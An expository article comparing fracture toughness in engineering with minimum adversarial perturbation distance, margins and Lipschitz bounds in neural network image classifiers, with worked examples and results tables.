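# Minimum adversarial perturbation distance as a counterpart of fracture toughness in neural networks

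## Fracture toughness and what makes it a material constant

Fracture toughness is a material's resistance to the growth of an existing crack. Engineers measure it as a single number on a small cracked sample, then use that number to calculate when a crack will run through a much larger part made of the same material, such as a wing panel or a pressure vessel. Neural networks have a weakness that looks similar. Changing an input too slightly for a person to notice can make a network give a wrong answer, and researchers measure the size of the smallest change that does so, called the minimum adversarial distance. If that distance behaved like toughness, researchers could use measurements on a few inputs to predict how a network will fail in use.

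### Why cracked parts break early

Solids break at stresses (force per unit area) far below what the attraction between their molecules should allow. In *The Phenomena of Rupture and Flow in Solids*, Griffith (1920) put the probable maximum strength of one English glass at about a million pounds per square inch, but ordinary rods of that glass broke at 24,900.

Griffith, an engineer at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, began studying fracture by looking at scratches on machine parts. Elasticity theory implied that a scratch multiplies the local stress two to six times, depending on its shape but not its size. A scratch one ten-thousandth of an inch deep should therefore weaken a one-inch shaft as much as a groove of the same shape a hundred times deeper. Tests showed that smaller scratches did less harm, so the highest stress in a part could not be what determines whether it breaks.

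Griffith turned to energy instead. A stretched plate stores elastic energy, as a spring does. When a crack in it lengthens, the material on either side relaxes and gives up some of that energy, but creating new surface costs energy, because the molecules on the two sides attract each other. Take a thin plate under stress σ with a crack of length 2a. Per unit of thickness, the crack releases energy πσ²a²/E, where E is the stiffness of the material, and its surfaces cost 4aγ, where γ is the energy per unit area of surface. The release grows with the square of the crack length and the cost only in proportion to it. Beyond a certain length, each further bit of growth releases more than it costs, and the crack runs. Setting the two rates equal gives the breaking stress:

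σ_f = √(2Eγ / πa)

Every variable on the right except the crack length is a property of the material. The product σ√a at fracture should therefore be the same for every cracked piece of the same glass.

To test this, Griffith cracked glass bulbs and tubes, annealed them to relieve the stresses left by the cracking, and burst them by internal pressure. As crack length in the bulbs increased from 0.15 to 0.89 inch, the breaking stress fell from 864 to 366 pounds per square inch. Across both bulbs and tubes, the product of stress and the square root of half the crack length stayed between 228 and 251, averaging 239. In the tubes, Griffith also varied the stress parallel to the crack from compression to tension, and the product hardly changed.

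The constancy deserves more weight than the apparent close match with the 266 that Griffith's theory predicted. His 1920 formula contains Poisson's ratio (a measure of how much a material narrows when stretched). The modern formula above omits this ratio and gives only about 133 for the same glass.

The result also explained why glass that looks sound is weak. Griffith calculated that ordinary rods must contain flaws at least two ten-thousandths of an inch wide, about ten thousand times the spacing of the molecules. Very thin fibres have less room for flaws, so they should be stronger, and the measured strength did rise from 24,900 pounds per square inch at a diameter of 0.04 inch to 491,000 at 0.00013 inch. Ordinary strength therefore depends on the specimen and its flaws, while σ√a was nearly a property of the glass itself.

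### One number for the load on a crack

Surface energy alone cannot account for the energy needed to break a metal, because the metal at a crack tip flows before it separates, and this flow absorbs far more energy than the new surface does. George Irwin, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, found a description of the crack that applies with or without this flow. His 1957 paper *Analysis of Stresses and Strains Near the End of a Crack* showed that the shape of the test piece, the load and the crack length affect the stresses near the crack tip only through a uniform stress parallel to the crack and the stress intensity factor, K. At a small distance r straight ahead of the tip, the stress pulling the crack open is K/√(2πr). Two cracks with the same K therefore have nearly the same stresses around their tips, even if one is in a laboratory sample and the other in a ship.

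For a crack of length a under stress σ,

K = Yσ√(πa)

where Y is a number that depends on geometry. It is 1 for a crack in the middle of a wide plate (with a then standing for half the crack's length) and about 1.12 for a short crack at an edge. Engineers look Y up in handbooks or compute it. The crack runs when K reaches a critical value, the fracture toughness K_IC. The unit, MPa√m, is a stress multiplied by the square root of a length, just as Griffith's product was.

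A worked example shows what the number is for. Suppose an alloy has K_IC = 25 MPa√m, a plausible value for a strong aluminium alloy, and a part made of it carries a stress of 150 MPa with a crack at its edge, so that Y = 1.12. Solving for the crack length at which K equals K_IC gives

a_c = (1/π) × (25 / (1.12 × 150))² ≈ 0.007 m

or about 7 mm. Because toughness enters as a square, an alloy with K_IC = 35 would tolerate a crack of nearly 14 mm under the same load. Raising the stress on the original alloy to 200 MPa would cut the critical length to 4 mm.

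### From a critical length to an inspection interval

A crack shorter than 7 mm can still grow until the part breaks, because repeated loading makes cracks grow at values of K well below K_IC. Engineers therefore need to know how much time a crack takes to reach the critical length. AFGROW's *Damage Tolerance Analysis Procedure*, a design handbook chapter on the website of a crack-growth program, describes how to calculate this for aircraft. The analyst combines K as a function of crack size, the history of stresses at the crack's location, and laboratory data on how fast cracks in the material grow at each K. The result is a curve of crack length against time in service, and the toughness determines the point on that curve at which the part breaks.

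The inspection schedule follows from the curve. *MIL-STD-1530C*, a US Air Force standard for the structural integrity of aircraft, requires repeat inspections at or before half the time a crack takes to grow from the smallest detectable size to the critical size. If inspectors can reliably find a 1.3 mm crack in the example part, and the curve shows that it takes 10,000 flights to grow to the critical size of 7 mm, they must inspect the part at least every 5,000 flights. A crack just too small to find at one inspection will then be detectable at the next, before it reaches the critical size.

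The handbook's default assumption is harsher: an ordinary depot inspection may miss a crack of 0.25 inch (6.4 mm), unless the manufacturer can show that it reliably finds smaller ones. In the example, that leaves less than a millimetre of growth before fracture. In AFGROW's simplified calculation, the growth rate is proportional to the fourth power of K. If Y is constant, the time a crack needs to grow from length a to the critical length a_c is then proportional to 1/a − 1/a_c. Growth from 1.3 mm to 7 mm takes about forty times as long as growth from 6.4 mm to 7 mm, so an ordinary inspection would ensure almost no time before fracture. The designer would have to lower the stress, arrange a more sensitive inspection or choose a tougher alloy. With K_IC = 35, a missed 6.4 mm crack would take more than five times as long to reach fracture.

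Knott (2015), in *Phenomena of rupture and flow in solids*, traces the safety assessments of ships, bridges, chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear power stations back to Griffith's paper. These assessments all assume that a small specimen has the same toughness as the structure.

### How laboratories measure it

The standard test for metals is E399, which the standards body ASTM sets out in *Standard Test Method for Linear-Elastic Plane-Strain Fracture Toughness KIc of Metallic Materials* (2012). The laboratory machines a notch into a small block and loads the block repeatedly until a fatigue crack grows from the notch, which gives a sharper tip than any cutting tool can. It then slowly bends or pulls the block and records the force against the opening of the crack. A provisional toughness, K_Q, is calculated from the force at which the slope of that record has dropped by 5 per cent, which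 corresponds to crack growth of about 2 per cent.

Two checks decide whether K_Q counts as K_IC. The highest force that the block sustained must not exceed the force used in the calculation by more than 10 per cent. And the ligament, the uncracked metal ahead of the crack, must measure at least

2.5 (K_Q / σ_y)²

where σ_y is the yield strength, the stress at which the metal begins to deform permanently. The reason for the size limit is that K describes the stresses around the tip only while the zone of permanently deformed metal is small compared with the specimen, and the size of that zone grows with (K/σ_y)². If a specimen fails either check, the laboratory needs a bigger one. ASTM cautions that nobody can be sure in advance of getting a valid result.

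Older versions of the rule, and many textbooks, apply the limit to the specimen's thickness B, as B ≥ 2.5(K_IC/σ_y)². For the example alloy, with a yield strength of 500 MPa, the minimum thickness is 6.25 mm. ASTM recommends proportions that make the ligament as long as the specimen is thick, so one at least 6.25 mm thick satisfies both versions.

In two studies, nine laboratories tested the same four metals, first with 180 bend specimens and then with 216 compact tension specimens. The figures below are in MPa√m, and the spread is the standard deviation between laboratories.

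| Metal | Bend: mean K_IC | Spread | Compact: mean K_IC | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2219-T851 aluminium alloy | 35.9 | 2.5 | 35.6 | 2.2 |
| 18Ni maraging steel | 57.0 | 4.0 | 59.1 | 2.7 |
| 4340 steel, tempered at 500 °F | 48.6 | 2.2 | 50.4 | 2.9 |
| 4340 steel, tempered at 800 °F | 87.8 | 4.1 | 87.8 | 3.1 |

Changing the shape of the specimen moved the mean by less than 4 per cent, and the spread between laboratories was at most about 7 per cent of the mean. Changing the heat treatment of the same steel moved the mean by more than 70 per cent, so the test can detect differences between materials that are much larger than its own scatter. The conditions were favourable, however, because the organisers chose metals of uniform composition and the analysts excluded results that departures from the validity rules had probably affected. ASTM also warns against applying the precision figures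 to other materials.

### What toughness depends on

Thickness affects toughness because it determines how freely the metal at the crack tip can flow. Near the faces of a plate, the metal can contract sideways, so it yields along slanted planes and absorbs a lot of energy. Deep inside a thick plate, the surrounding metal prevents this contraction. The slanted borders of the fracture surface, called shear lips, take up a smaller share of a thicker plate. According to the University of Western Australia's *Effect of thickness*, toughness falls as thickness increases until the shear lips have a negligible effect, then settles at a constant minimum. This minimum is K_IC, and an engineer who uses it for a thinner part will usually err on the safe side.

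Even in metals, K_IC is slightly less independent of the specimen than textbooks suggest, but engineers know the direction and cause of the variation. Wallin (2005) points out that most of the alloys on which E399 was based resist a crack more strongly as it advances. For such alloys, measured toughness tended to rise with specimen size rather than fall, and much of the data suggested that the ligament, not the thickness, controlled the value. At NASA, Jones and Brown, in *The Influence of Crack Length and Thickness in Plane Strain Fracture Toughness*, had found moderate variation in K_IC even among specimens within the proposed size limits. The current edition of E399, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Linear-Elastic Plane-Strain Fracture Toughness of Metallic Materials* (2024), states that larger specimens can give higher results. This is partly because the test allows the crack to grow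 by up to 2 per cent of the specimen's width, which is a longer distance in a larger specimen. An optional second measure fixes the growth at 0.5 mm instead and depends less on size.

Temperature and loading rate also change toughness, according to AFGROW's *Fracture Toughness*, another chapter of the same handbook. Many structural steels become brittle in the cold, and a sudden blow can have a similar effect. ASTM therefore requires laboratories to report the test temperature and, in the ordinary test, to raise K by 0.55 to 2.75 MPa√m per second. At that rate, the example alloy would break in 9 to 45 seconds. Toughness also depends on the crack's direction, because rolling and forging give metal a grain. A plate can be tougher against a crack running across the grain than against one running along it, and a two-letter code records which direction the laboratory tested.

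A further dependence is on the way the load moves the faces of the crack. Fracture mechanics distinguishes three modes. In mode I the faces pull straight apart. In mode II they slide over each other in the direction in which the crack is heading, and in mode III they slide sideways, as in tearing a sheet of paper. Each mode has its own stress intensity factor, and the "I" in K_IC means that the number belongs to mode I. Real parts often combine the modes. The simplest rule for such cases adds up the energy that each mode would release and predicts fracture when

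K_I² + K_II² + (E′/2μ) K_III² = K_IC²

where μ is the material's stiffness in shear and E′ its stiffness in tension, adjusted for thickness. If the example part had K_I = 20 and K_II = 12, the combined value would be √(400 + 144) ≈ 23.3, just short of 25. The rule assumes that the crack continues straight ahead. Cracks under sliding loads tend to turn, so engineers use more elaborate versions and check them by experiment. Even the simple rule gives a definite prediction for loads that the mode I test never applied.

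### When the scatter itself is predictable

Fracture toughness is hardest to treat as a material constant in ferritic steels, the common structural steels used in ships, bridges and reactor vessels. As they cool, these steels change from ductile to brittle over a range of temperatures, and within that range identical specimens can differ in toughness by a factor of two or more. Fracture there starts by cleavage, the sudden splitting of a metal grain, at a weak spot near the crack front, and the location of the nearest weak spot is a matter of chance. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Linear-Elastic Plane-Strain Fracture Toughness of Metallic Materials* (2023) states that such specimens give lower and more variable values, rules out the K_IC test for them, and refers users to standard E1921.

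E1921 makes use of a regularity known as the master curve. For a very wide range of ferritic steels, the median toughness of specimens one inch (25.4 mm) thick follows the same curve:

K_median = 30 + 70 exp[0.019 (T − T₀)]

with K in MPa√m and temperature in °C. The only quantity that differs from steel to steel is T₀, the temperature at which the median is 100. A laboratory can estimate it from as few as six valid tests. At 50 °C below T₀ the curve gives a median of 57, and at 50 °C above it, 211.

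The scatter around the median also has a fixed form. The probability that a specimen has broken by the time the load reaches K is

P = 1 − exp{−[(K − 20)/(K₀ − 20)]⁴}

where K₀, the value by which 63 per cent of specimens have broken, follows from the median. At T₀ itself, nine specimens in ten should break between about 62 and 135. The effect of size is part of the same theory. A longer crack front passes more potential weak spots, so thicker specimens break earlier: with a doubled thickness, the median of 100 drops to about 87. An engineer cannot say at what load a given specimen will break, but can state the load at which only one in twenty will have broken, and can do so for a temperature and a thickness that nobody has tested.

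### Four requirements

Toughness thus varies with temperature, loading rate, direction and, to some extent, specimen size, and in ferritic steels it also varies randomly. Engineers still treat it as a material constant because they know how it varies and can correct for it. Only unpredictable variation disqualifies a quantity from being treated this way.

Experience with fracture toughness suggests four requirements for a quantity meant to serve the same purpose in another field. They were written for the comparison with neural networks and do not come from an engineering standard.

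1. There is a repeatable test. Different laboratories that follow the same written procedure get nearly the same value, and the procedure identifies results that do not count.
2. The value is independent of the specimen. It belongs to the material and not to the particular piece on the bench, or else it changes with the piece in a way that the tester can calculate.
3. The value transfers between kinds of loading by a known rule, so that a test under one kind of load predicts failure under another.
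4. The value predicts failure in an untested part, as K_IC = 25 led to a critical crack of 7 mm in a part that no one had broken.

Fracture toughness does not meet all four criteria equally well. It is repeatable and predicts failure in untested parts well, but the rule for mixed loading is approximate and measured values still depend somewhat on specimen size. It would be unreasonable to hold the neural network counterpart to a stricter standard. Prediction is the most important criterion, because without it even a perfectly repeatable value would only describe the test that produced it.

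### Terms from machine learning

The networks in question are mostly classifiers. A classifier assigns an input, such as an image stored as a long list of pixel values, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "lorry". A neural network does this by computing a score for every class and choosing the class with the highest score. It computes the scores from the input and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the network's errors on examples whose correct class is known.

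An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make the network give a wrong output. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that image classifiers that did well on ordinary test images misclassified the same images after changes people could hardly see.

Calling a change small requires a way to measure it, and researchers mostly use the ℓp norms. For a perturbation δ with entries δ₁, δ₂ and so on,

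‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + …)^(1/p)

The ℓp norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes when p = 1 and ordinary length when p = 2. As p approaches infinity, it approaches the largest absolute change, which is the ℓ∞ norm. Researchers also use ℓ0, the number of entries changed, although it is not strictly a norm. A perturbation that changes one pixel value by 0.3, another by −0.4 and no others has size 0.7 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2, 0.4 in ℓ∞ and 2 in ℓ0. A statement about the smallest perturbation that fools a network therefore has a definite meaning only for a specified norm.

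A threat model is the set of changes an attacker is allowed to make. It usually consists of a type of change and a limit on its size, ε. One common threat model for small colour images, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

Adversarial training is the most widely used method for making a network harder to fool. In ordinary training the network learns from examples as they are. In adversarial training, the procedure first searches, for each example, for a perturbation within the threat model that makes the network's error as large as possible, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that perturbed example. As a formula, with weights θ, input x, correct class y and an error measure L, the procedure looks for

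min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Adversarial training uses a chosen norm and limit ε, so it trains the network against one kind of perturbation, up to one size.

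## The minimum adversarial distance and the margin, defined

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, each with its own class. The decision boundary is the surface where these regions meet. The minimum adversarial distance at an input is its distance to the nearest point on the boundary.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, wrote this as an optimization problem. If k(x) is the class that the network assigns to input x, then

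Δ(x) = min ‖r‖₂ over all r with k(x + r) ≠ k(x)

Any other ℓp norm can replace ℓ2. For images, researchers usually also require every pixel value of x + r to be in the permitted range.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), compares this problem with the one that adversarial training solves at every step, which is to find the most damaging perturbation within a size limit ε. Solving the second problem for many inputs shows how often a network fails at that ε, but not how far each input was from failing. Both problems concern the worst direction. In most random directions the boundary is far from the input, so random noise must be very large to change a decision.

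### The linear case

For a linear classifier the distance has an exact formula. Suppose there are two classes and one score, w·x + b, whose sign decides the class. Adding r to the input changes the score by w·r. The size of that change is at most ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂, and it reaches this maximum when r points along w. To bring the score to zero, r must therefore have a length of at least

Δ(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

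and a step of this length straight towards the boundary is enough.

If w = (3, 4) and an input has a score of 10, the length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5 and the distance is 10/5 = 2. The perturbation that achieves this distance is (−1.2, −1.6), which has length 2 and changes the score by 3 × (−1.2) + 4 × (−1.6) = −10. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) shows that other norms only change how one measures w. For ℓ∞, the divisor is |3| + |4| = 7, so the distance is 10/7, or about 1.43.

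With more than two classes, each class has its own score and its own w. The distance from x to the boundary between the predicted class and another class is the gap between their scores divided by the length of the difference between their w's, and Δ(x) is the smallest of these distances. The class with the nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest score. For example, a class that scores 10 points below the predicted class, with a divisor of 5, is at distance 2, while a class that scores 12 points below, with a divisor of 12, is at distance 1.

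### From one input to a whole network

Δ(x) describes a network at one input. The simplest way to describe the whole network is to average. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided each distance by the length of the input and took the mean over a test set:

ρ_adv = average of Δ(x) / ‖x‖₂

They computed it for six networks. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes.

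| Network | Images | Test error | ρ_adv |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 1% | 0.20 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 1.7% | 0.11 |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 0.023 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 0.030 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 |

On average, a perturbation with about a five-hundredth of the image's length was enough to fool GoogLeNet. These figures are upper estimates, because the search may have missed a shorter perturbation. The figures for two networks tested on the same images differ by a factor of less than two, whereas those for MNIST and ImageNet differ by a factor of 40 to 100. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the more accurate network was easier to fool.

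Networks with the same average distance can have very different patterns of failure. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) therefore proposed two measures for a chosen ε. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose distance is at most ε. Adversarial severity is the average distance among those inputs, so a lower number is worse. In the paper's experiments, ε was 20 steps on the pixel scale from 0 to 255. The two measures can rank networks differently. If half of one network's inputs fail at around 19 steps, and a twentieth of another's fail at a single step, the second network has the better frequency and the worse severity. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important in most cases.

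The worst case, the smallest distance at any input, has limited use. It is zero over all possible inputs for any network that uses more than one class, because some inputs lie right next to the boundary. The smallest distance in a test set depends on how many inputs the tester tried, and it never rises as inputs are added. Ferritic steel behaves similarly, because a longer crack front meets more weak spots, but engineers have a formula for the effect in steel.

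The robustness curve keeps all the distances. Göpfert and colleagues proposed plotting, for every ε, the share of inputs that some perturbation of size ε or less can make the network misclassify:

R(ε) = share of inputs x, with correct class y, for which some x′ within ε of x has k(x′) ≠ y

Inputs that the network gets wrong without any perturbation count as failures, so R(0) is the ordinary error rate. Göpfert and colleagues also define a margin curve, which counts only changed decisions, whether the original decision was right or wrong, and starts at zero. This curve is the cumulative distribution of Δ. Its height at ε is Bastani's adversarial frequency, and the area between it and the line at 1 is the average distance.

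### Networks that change places

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, tested how misleading a single point on the curve can be. They used ℓ∞ attacks on five versions of one small image network, each trained on CIFAR-10 by a different method. KW, Wong and Kolter's method, trains the network to reduce a provable upper limit on its error under attack. The two MMR methods push the decision boundary away from the training examples. The figures are shares of test images misclassified.

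| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| KW | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| MMR with adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| MMR for all norms | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training gives the most robust of the five networks at 1/255 but the least robust of the four protected networks at 8/255, where KW has the lowest error by a wide margin. All three values of ε are within the range that researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 papers on robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results for only one threshold.

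They also proved that the ranking of two classifiers by error can reverse any number of times as the threshold changes. For any two disjoint finite sets of thresholds, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier has the lower error at every threshold in the first set and the other has the lower error at every threshold in the second.

Which of two classifiers fails on more inputs can depend on the perturbation size ε. Suppose seven inputs lie on a line, with four in the left class, two at −1.5 and two at −3.5, and three in the right class, one at 10.5 and two at 12.5. Classifier A has its boundary at 0 and classifier B at 10. Both classify every input correctly, but A's boundary is close to the left class and B's is close to the right. At ε = 1, A fails on none of the inputs and B fails on one. At ε = 2, A fails on two and B on one. At ε = 3, A fails on two and B on three,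 and at ε = 4, A fails on four and B on three. The classifier with fewer failures changes at each step, although B has the larger average distance from its boundary, 7.9 against 6.5.

The theorem only proves that data of this kind exist, but the CIFAR-10 results show that the robustness curves of real networks cross too. For two alloys with different K_IC, the curves of breaking stress against crack length differ only by a constant factor, as long as the conditions for K_IC hold, so the alloy with the higher K_IC withstands a higher stress at every crack length. Robustness curves that cross therefore cannot come from a family in which a single number like K_IC fixes the whole curve.

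### The logit margin and its link to distance

The logit margin, the gap between the highest score and the second highest, takes much less computation than the distance because it requires running the network only once. But the margin is in units of score and the distance is in units of input, so the margin can change while the distance stays the same. In the linear example, multiplying w and b by ten raises the score from 10 to 100 and the length of w from 5 to 50, but the distance is still 2. Similarly, multiplying the weights and offsets of a deep network's last layer by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any decision or distance.

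A Lipschitz constant connects the two. Write m(x) for the margin, and suppose that it changes by at most L_m for each unit of distance moved in the input. A perturbation that changes the decision has to bring the margin down to zero, so its length times L_m must be at least m(x). Therefore

Δ(x) ≥ m(x) / L_m

In the linear example L_m is 5 and the bound is exact.

Often the known constant, L, is for the whole list of scores and not for the difference between two of them. The bound then needs an extra factor, because one perturbation can lower the top score and raise its rival at the same time. As a short proof in *FragileFlow* (2026) shows, if no score moves by more than some amount, the margin can fall by up to twice that amount. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, gives the general form, with inputs and scores both measured in the same ℓp norm:

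Δ(x) ≥ m(x) / (2^(1−1/p) L)

The factor is 2 for ℓ∞ and √2 for ℓ2. It is smaller for ℓ2 because a change of length 1 in the scores can narrow the gap between two of them by at most √2, which happens when one falls by 1/√2 and the other rises by 1/√2.

The bound depends on how the network assigns scores to the classes, even when its decisions stay the same. If the linear classifier scores one class as half of w·x + b and the other as minus half, L is about 3.54 and the bound is 10/(√2 × 3.54) = 2, which is the true distance. If it scores one class as the full w·x + b and the other as a constant zero, L is 5 and the bound drops to 1.41.

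For deep networks, computing L exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. The usual upper bound multiplies the maximum stretch factors of all the layers. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared this bound with a lower bound, the steepest slope at any training example they checked. For ResNet50, a common image network, the upper bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger.

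The lower limit is probably much closer to the true steepest slope. In a two-dimensional toy problem, where Khromov and Singh could sample a million points across the whole input space, the steepest slope they found was 144, compared with a lower limit of 136 and an upper limit of 389. But only an upper limit guarantees a minimum adversarial distance, and for a network like ResNet50 the guaranteed distance is too small to be useful. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, describe numerical limits on standard networks as vacuous.

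One way around this is to use only the slope near the input, as a theorem in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) does. Zhang and colleagues estimate L locally to detect attacks. An input that has just crossed the boundary must have a small margin, so their detector rejects every input whose margin is below a threshold proportional to L times ε. On an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.5 in ℓ2, one version of the detector rejected 93.6 per cent of unperturbed images. On an adversarially trained network, it rejected 32.2 per cent and still caught at least 99 per cent of successful attacks. In the ordinary network, then, most images had margins too small, relative to the estimated slope, to show that they were safe.

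*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) proves that a large margin does not rule out a steep slope. For any two values, some classifier has a point whose margin exceeds the first and whose local Lipschitz constant exceeds the second. Such a point need not be close to the boundary, because only the ratio of margin to slope is informative about distance. Multiplying the score of the linear classifier above by a large enough number makes its margin and slope exceed both values, but its distance remains 2.

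### Margins that rank inputs correctly

For some purposes, margins would only need to put inputs in the same order as distances do. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a network with this property margin-consistent. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every ε, some cutoff on the margin separates the fragile inputs, those with distance up to ε, from all the others.

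To see how close real networks come, they tested 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For each of the 10,000 test images, they estimated the ℓ∞ distance with an attack that searches for the nearest boundary point. They compared the two orderings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

In 30 of the 32 networks, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85. If there are no ties, the margin puts 84 to 92 per cent of image pairs in the right order in these networks. τ was 0.66 to 0.80 in ten networks trained for ℓ2 and 0.63 to 0.78 in five ImageNet networks. In the 30 consistent networks, a cutoff on the margin that flagged 95 per cent of the images with distances up to 8/255 also flagged 12 to 33 per cent of the images with larger distances.

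The two exceptions had τ of 0.28 and 0.43, and the same kind of cutoff flagged more than 80 per cent of their sturdy images. Both were trained with methods that try to increase the distance to the boundary directly. Neither network was weak, and one classified 64 per cent of images correctly under attack at 8/255, the third-best result among the CIFAR-10 networks. Across the whole set, Ngnawé and colleagues found no relation between robustness and τ.

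A Lipschitz constant does not guarantee that inputs with larger margins are farther from the boundary either. If L_m is 10, an input at distance 1 can have any margin up to 10, and one at distance 2 any margin up to 20. Their margins could therefore be 9 and 3, which reverses the order. Ngnawé and colleagues suspect that margin consistency appears when the layers before the last one preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in directions that lead to the boundary. They partly corrected the two exceptions by training a small additional network on 5,000 examples to predict the ordering from the output of those layers, which raised τ to 0.57 and 0.62.

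Where margin consistency holds, a small sample of images can be used to estimate a network's robustness, much as engineers make predictions from a small specimen. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 randomly chosen images, found the margin that best corresponded to a distance of 8/255, and used it to estimate how many of all 10,000 images the network would still classify correctly under attack. The estimates were accurate for the consistent networks but poor for the two exceptions. The cutoff must also be found separately for each network. On CIFAR-10, the margin that detected 95 per cent of the fragile images ranged from 1.2 to 11.0 across networks for the same distance.

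Two inputs at the same distance can also have different amounts of unsafe space around them, which neither the distance nor the margin measures. The evidence is also limited to networks with adversarial training. Ngnawé and colleagues note that the distance may mean little in a network that fails on every input at the usual ε. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) later applied the idea to slides of lung tumours and accepted the same restriction.

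### What would be the material, and what the specimen

With networks there is a choice about what counts as the material and what as the specimen.

If the material is one trained network and the specimens are inputs, the distance can correspond to fracture toughness only if it is the same for every input or varies in a way that one can calculate. It is not the same for every input. In the adversarially trained network that Risse and colleagues used, 38 per cent of images were misclassified at a perturbation of 1/255 or less, including those misclassified without any perturbation, while 8 per cent were still classified correctly at 8/255. The distance at one input is more like the breaking strength of one of Griffith's glass rods, which depended on the flaws in that rod.

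Setting the two formulas side by side shows what would correspond to toughness:

breaking stress = K_IC / (Y√(πa))

Δ(x) ≥ m(x) / L_m

In the first formula, K_IC is a property of the material, while the crack length and geometry are properties of the part. In the second, m(x) varies with the input, and L_m is a property of the network. The Lipschitz constant L_m therefore corresponds to K_IC, except that a high value means a fragile network. L_m is the same for every input only because it is defined as a maximum over all of them. The comparison is also limited because the first formula predicts when the part breaks, while the second only gives a distance within which the network cannot fail. Another limit is that L_m has no fixed scale. Multiplying the last layer by ten multiplies L_m by ten, so comparing two networks by L_m makes sense only after their margins are put on a common scale.

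Networks trained from the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of layers before training, can differ widely in robustness. The architecture therefore does not work well as the material, with those networks as its specimens. The five networks of Risse and colleagues share one architecture, and their errors at 4/255 run from 0.57 to 0.99. Eight of the networks that Ngnawé and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 were ResNet-18s, and they classified between 37 and 56 per cent of images correctly at 8/255. The Lipschitz constant is no more consistent within an architecture. Khromov and Singh followed two simple networks through training, and the lower bound on the constant grew 63-fold in one and 40-fold in the other, which had much wider layers.

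The same problem arises in metals, so engineers report a separate K_IC for each heat treatment of a steel. A network's architecture is like the alloy's composition, and its training is like the heat treatment.

The training recipe alone cannot be the counterpart of the material either, because its effect depends on the size of the network. According to *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023), both upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant peak near the size at which a network can just fit all its training examples.

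The remaining candidate for the material is the combination of architecture, size, training recipe and training data. A specimen would be one training run, and runs would differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. Repeated runs might well agree closely, as the nine laboratories did when they tested pieces of the same metal. But such a constant would save little work, because a developer who has matched the architecture, size, recipe and data has already built the whole network. An engineer, by contrast, can test a small block of the alloy used in a wing, and the block costs far less than the wing. If a specimen that saves work exists for networks, it is more likely to be a small set of inputs to a network that is already trained.

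## How the distance is measured

Testers cannot compute the minimum adversarial distance exactly for most networks, so they bound it from above and below. They search for a perturbation that changes the network's decision, and its size is an upper bound because the smallest such perturbation cannot be larger. They get a lower bound, called a certified radius, by proving that no perturbation up to that size changes the decision.

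### Searching for the nearest boundary point

DeepFool, the search method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the formula for linear classifiers repeatedly. It approximates the network with a linear classifier by replacing each class score with its tangent at the current point, then takes the shortest step to that classifier's boundary. It repeats this from each new point until the decision changes. Finally, it lengthens the total perturbation by 2 per cent to move the input across the network's boundary.

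Suppose an input is a single number x, the score is x² − 1, and the search starts at x = 3. The boundary is at 1, so the true distance is 2. The score at 3 is 8 and its slope is 6, so the first step is 8/6 = 1.33. The next two steps are 0.53 and 0.13, which bring x to 1.01. After another step or two, x is almost at the boundary, and lengthening the total move by 2% gives an estimate of 2.04.

DeepFool can miss the nearest boundary point when a network has thousands of inputs, because the score may fall steeply towards a distant part of the boundary and stay flat towards a closer part. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not guarantee that DeepFool finds the minimum.

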